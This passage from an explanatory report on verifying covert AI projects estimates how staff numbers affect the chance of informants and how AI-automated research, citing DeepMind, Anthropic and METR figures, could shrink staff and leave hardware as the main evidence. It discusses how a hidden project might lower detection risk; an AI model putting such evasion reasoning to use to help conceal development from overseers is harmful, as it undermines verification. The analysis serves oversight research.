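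More sites also need more people. If twenty sites each required ten extra technicians, the project would have 700 staff instead of 500. At the same rate of informing, the chance of at least one informant in three years would rise from 30% to about 39%. Distributed training therefore shifts some of the risk of detection from buildings to staff.

### When AI does the research

Automated research could leave hardware as the main evidence of a covert project. An AI system that designs experiments and writes code can replace some of the project's specialists, but it needs chips to run on. If the project could manage with 100 specialists instead of 500, the chance of an informant would fall from 30% to about 7%, while its need for compute would stay the same or grow.

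Developers disagree about how close this is. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) summarises a Google DeepMind report from October 2026. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but people still had to edit about 88% of changes. Staff delegated 11.9% of code submissions entirely to AI agents in September, up from 7.5% in April. People remained essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and diagnosing problems in training. The company found no significant acceleration of its AI research as a whole, based largely on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists.

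Six weeks later DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed its faster model development to AI that helps improve its successors, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. He still expected human oversight to remain essential. The October report had measured a slightly faster rise in Gemini's capabilities since April, but the difference was not statistically significant. The effect may have become clear only after the report, or Kavukcuoglu may have been describing it more generously.

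Anthropic appears to be further along. Infobae reports that, by the company's own measure, Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026 and took part in more than 90%. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated how much this had helped. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own research probably caused most of the increase.

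A project that doubles its pace of research with AI may still need more than half its staff, since the rest of the work may be beyond what AI can yet do. At DeepMind's October level of automation, a covert project would still need most of its 500 specialists. It would also need a capable model for the automated work. Using an open-weight model would avoid leaving records with a rival, but the project would have to run it on its own chips, leaving fewer for training.
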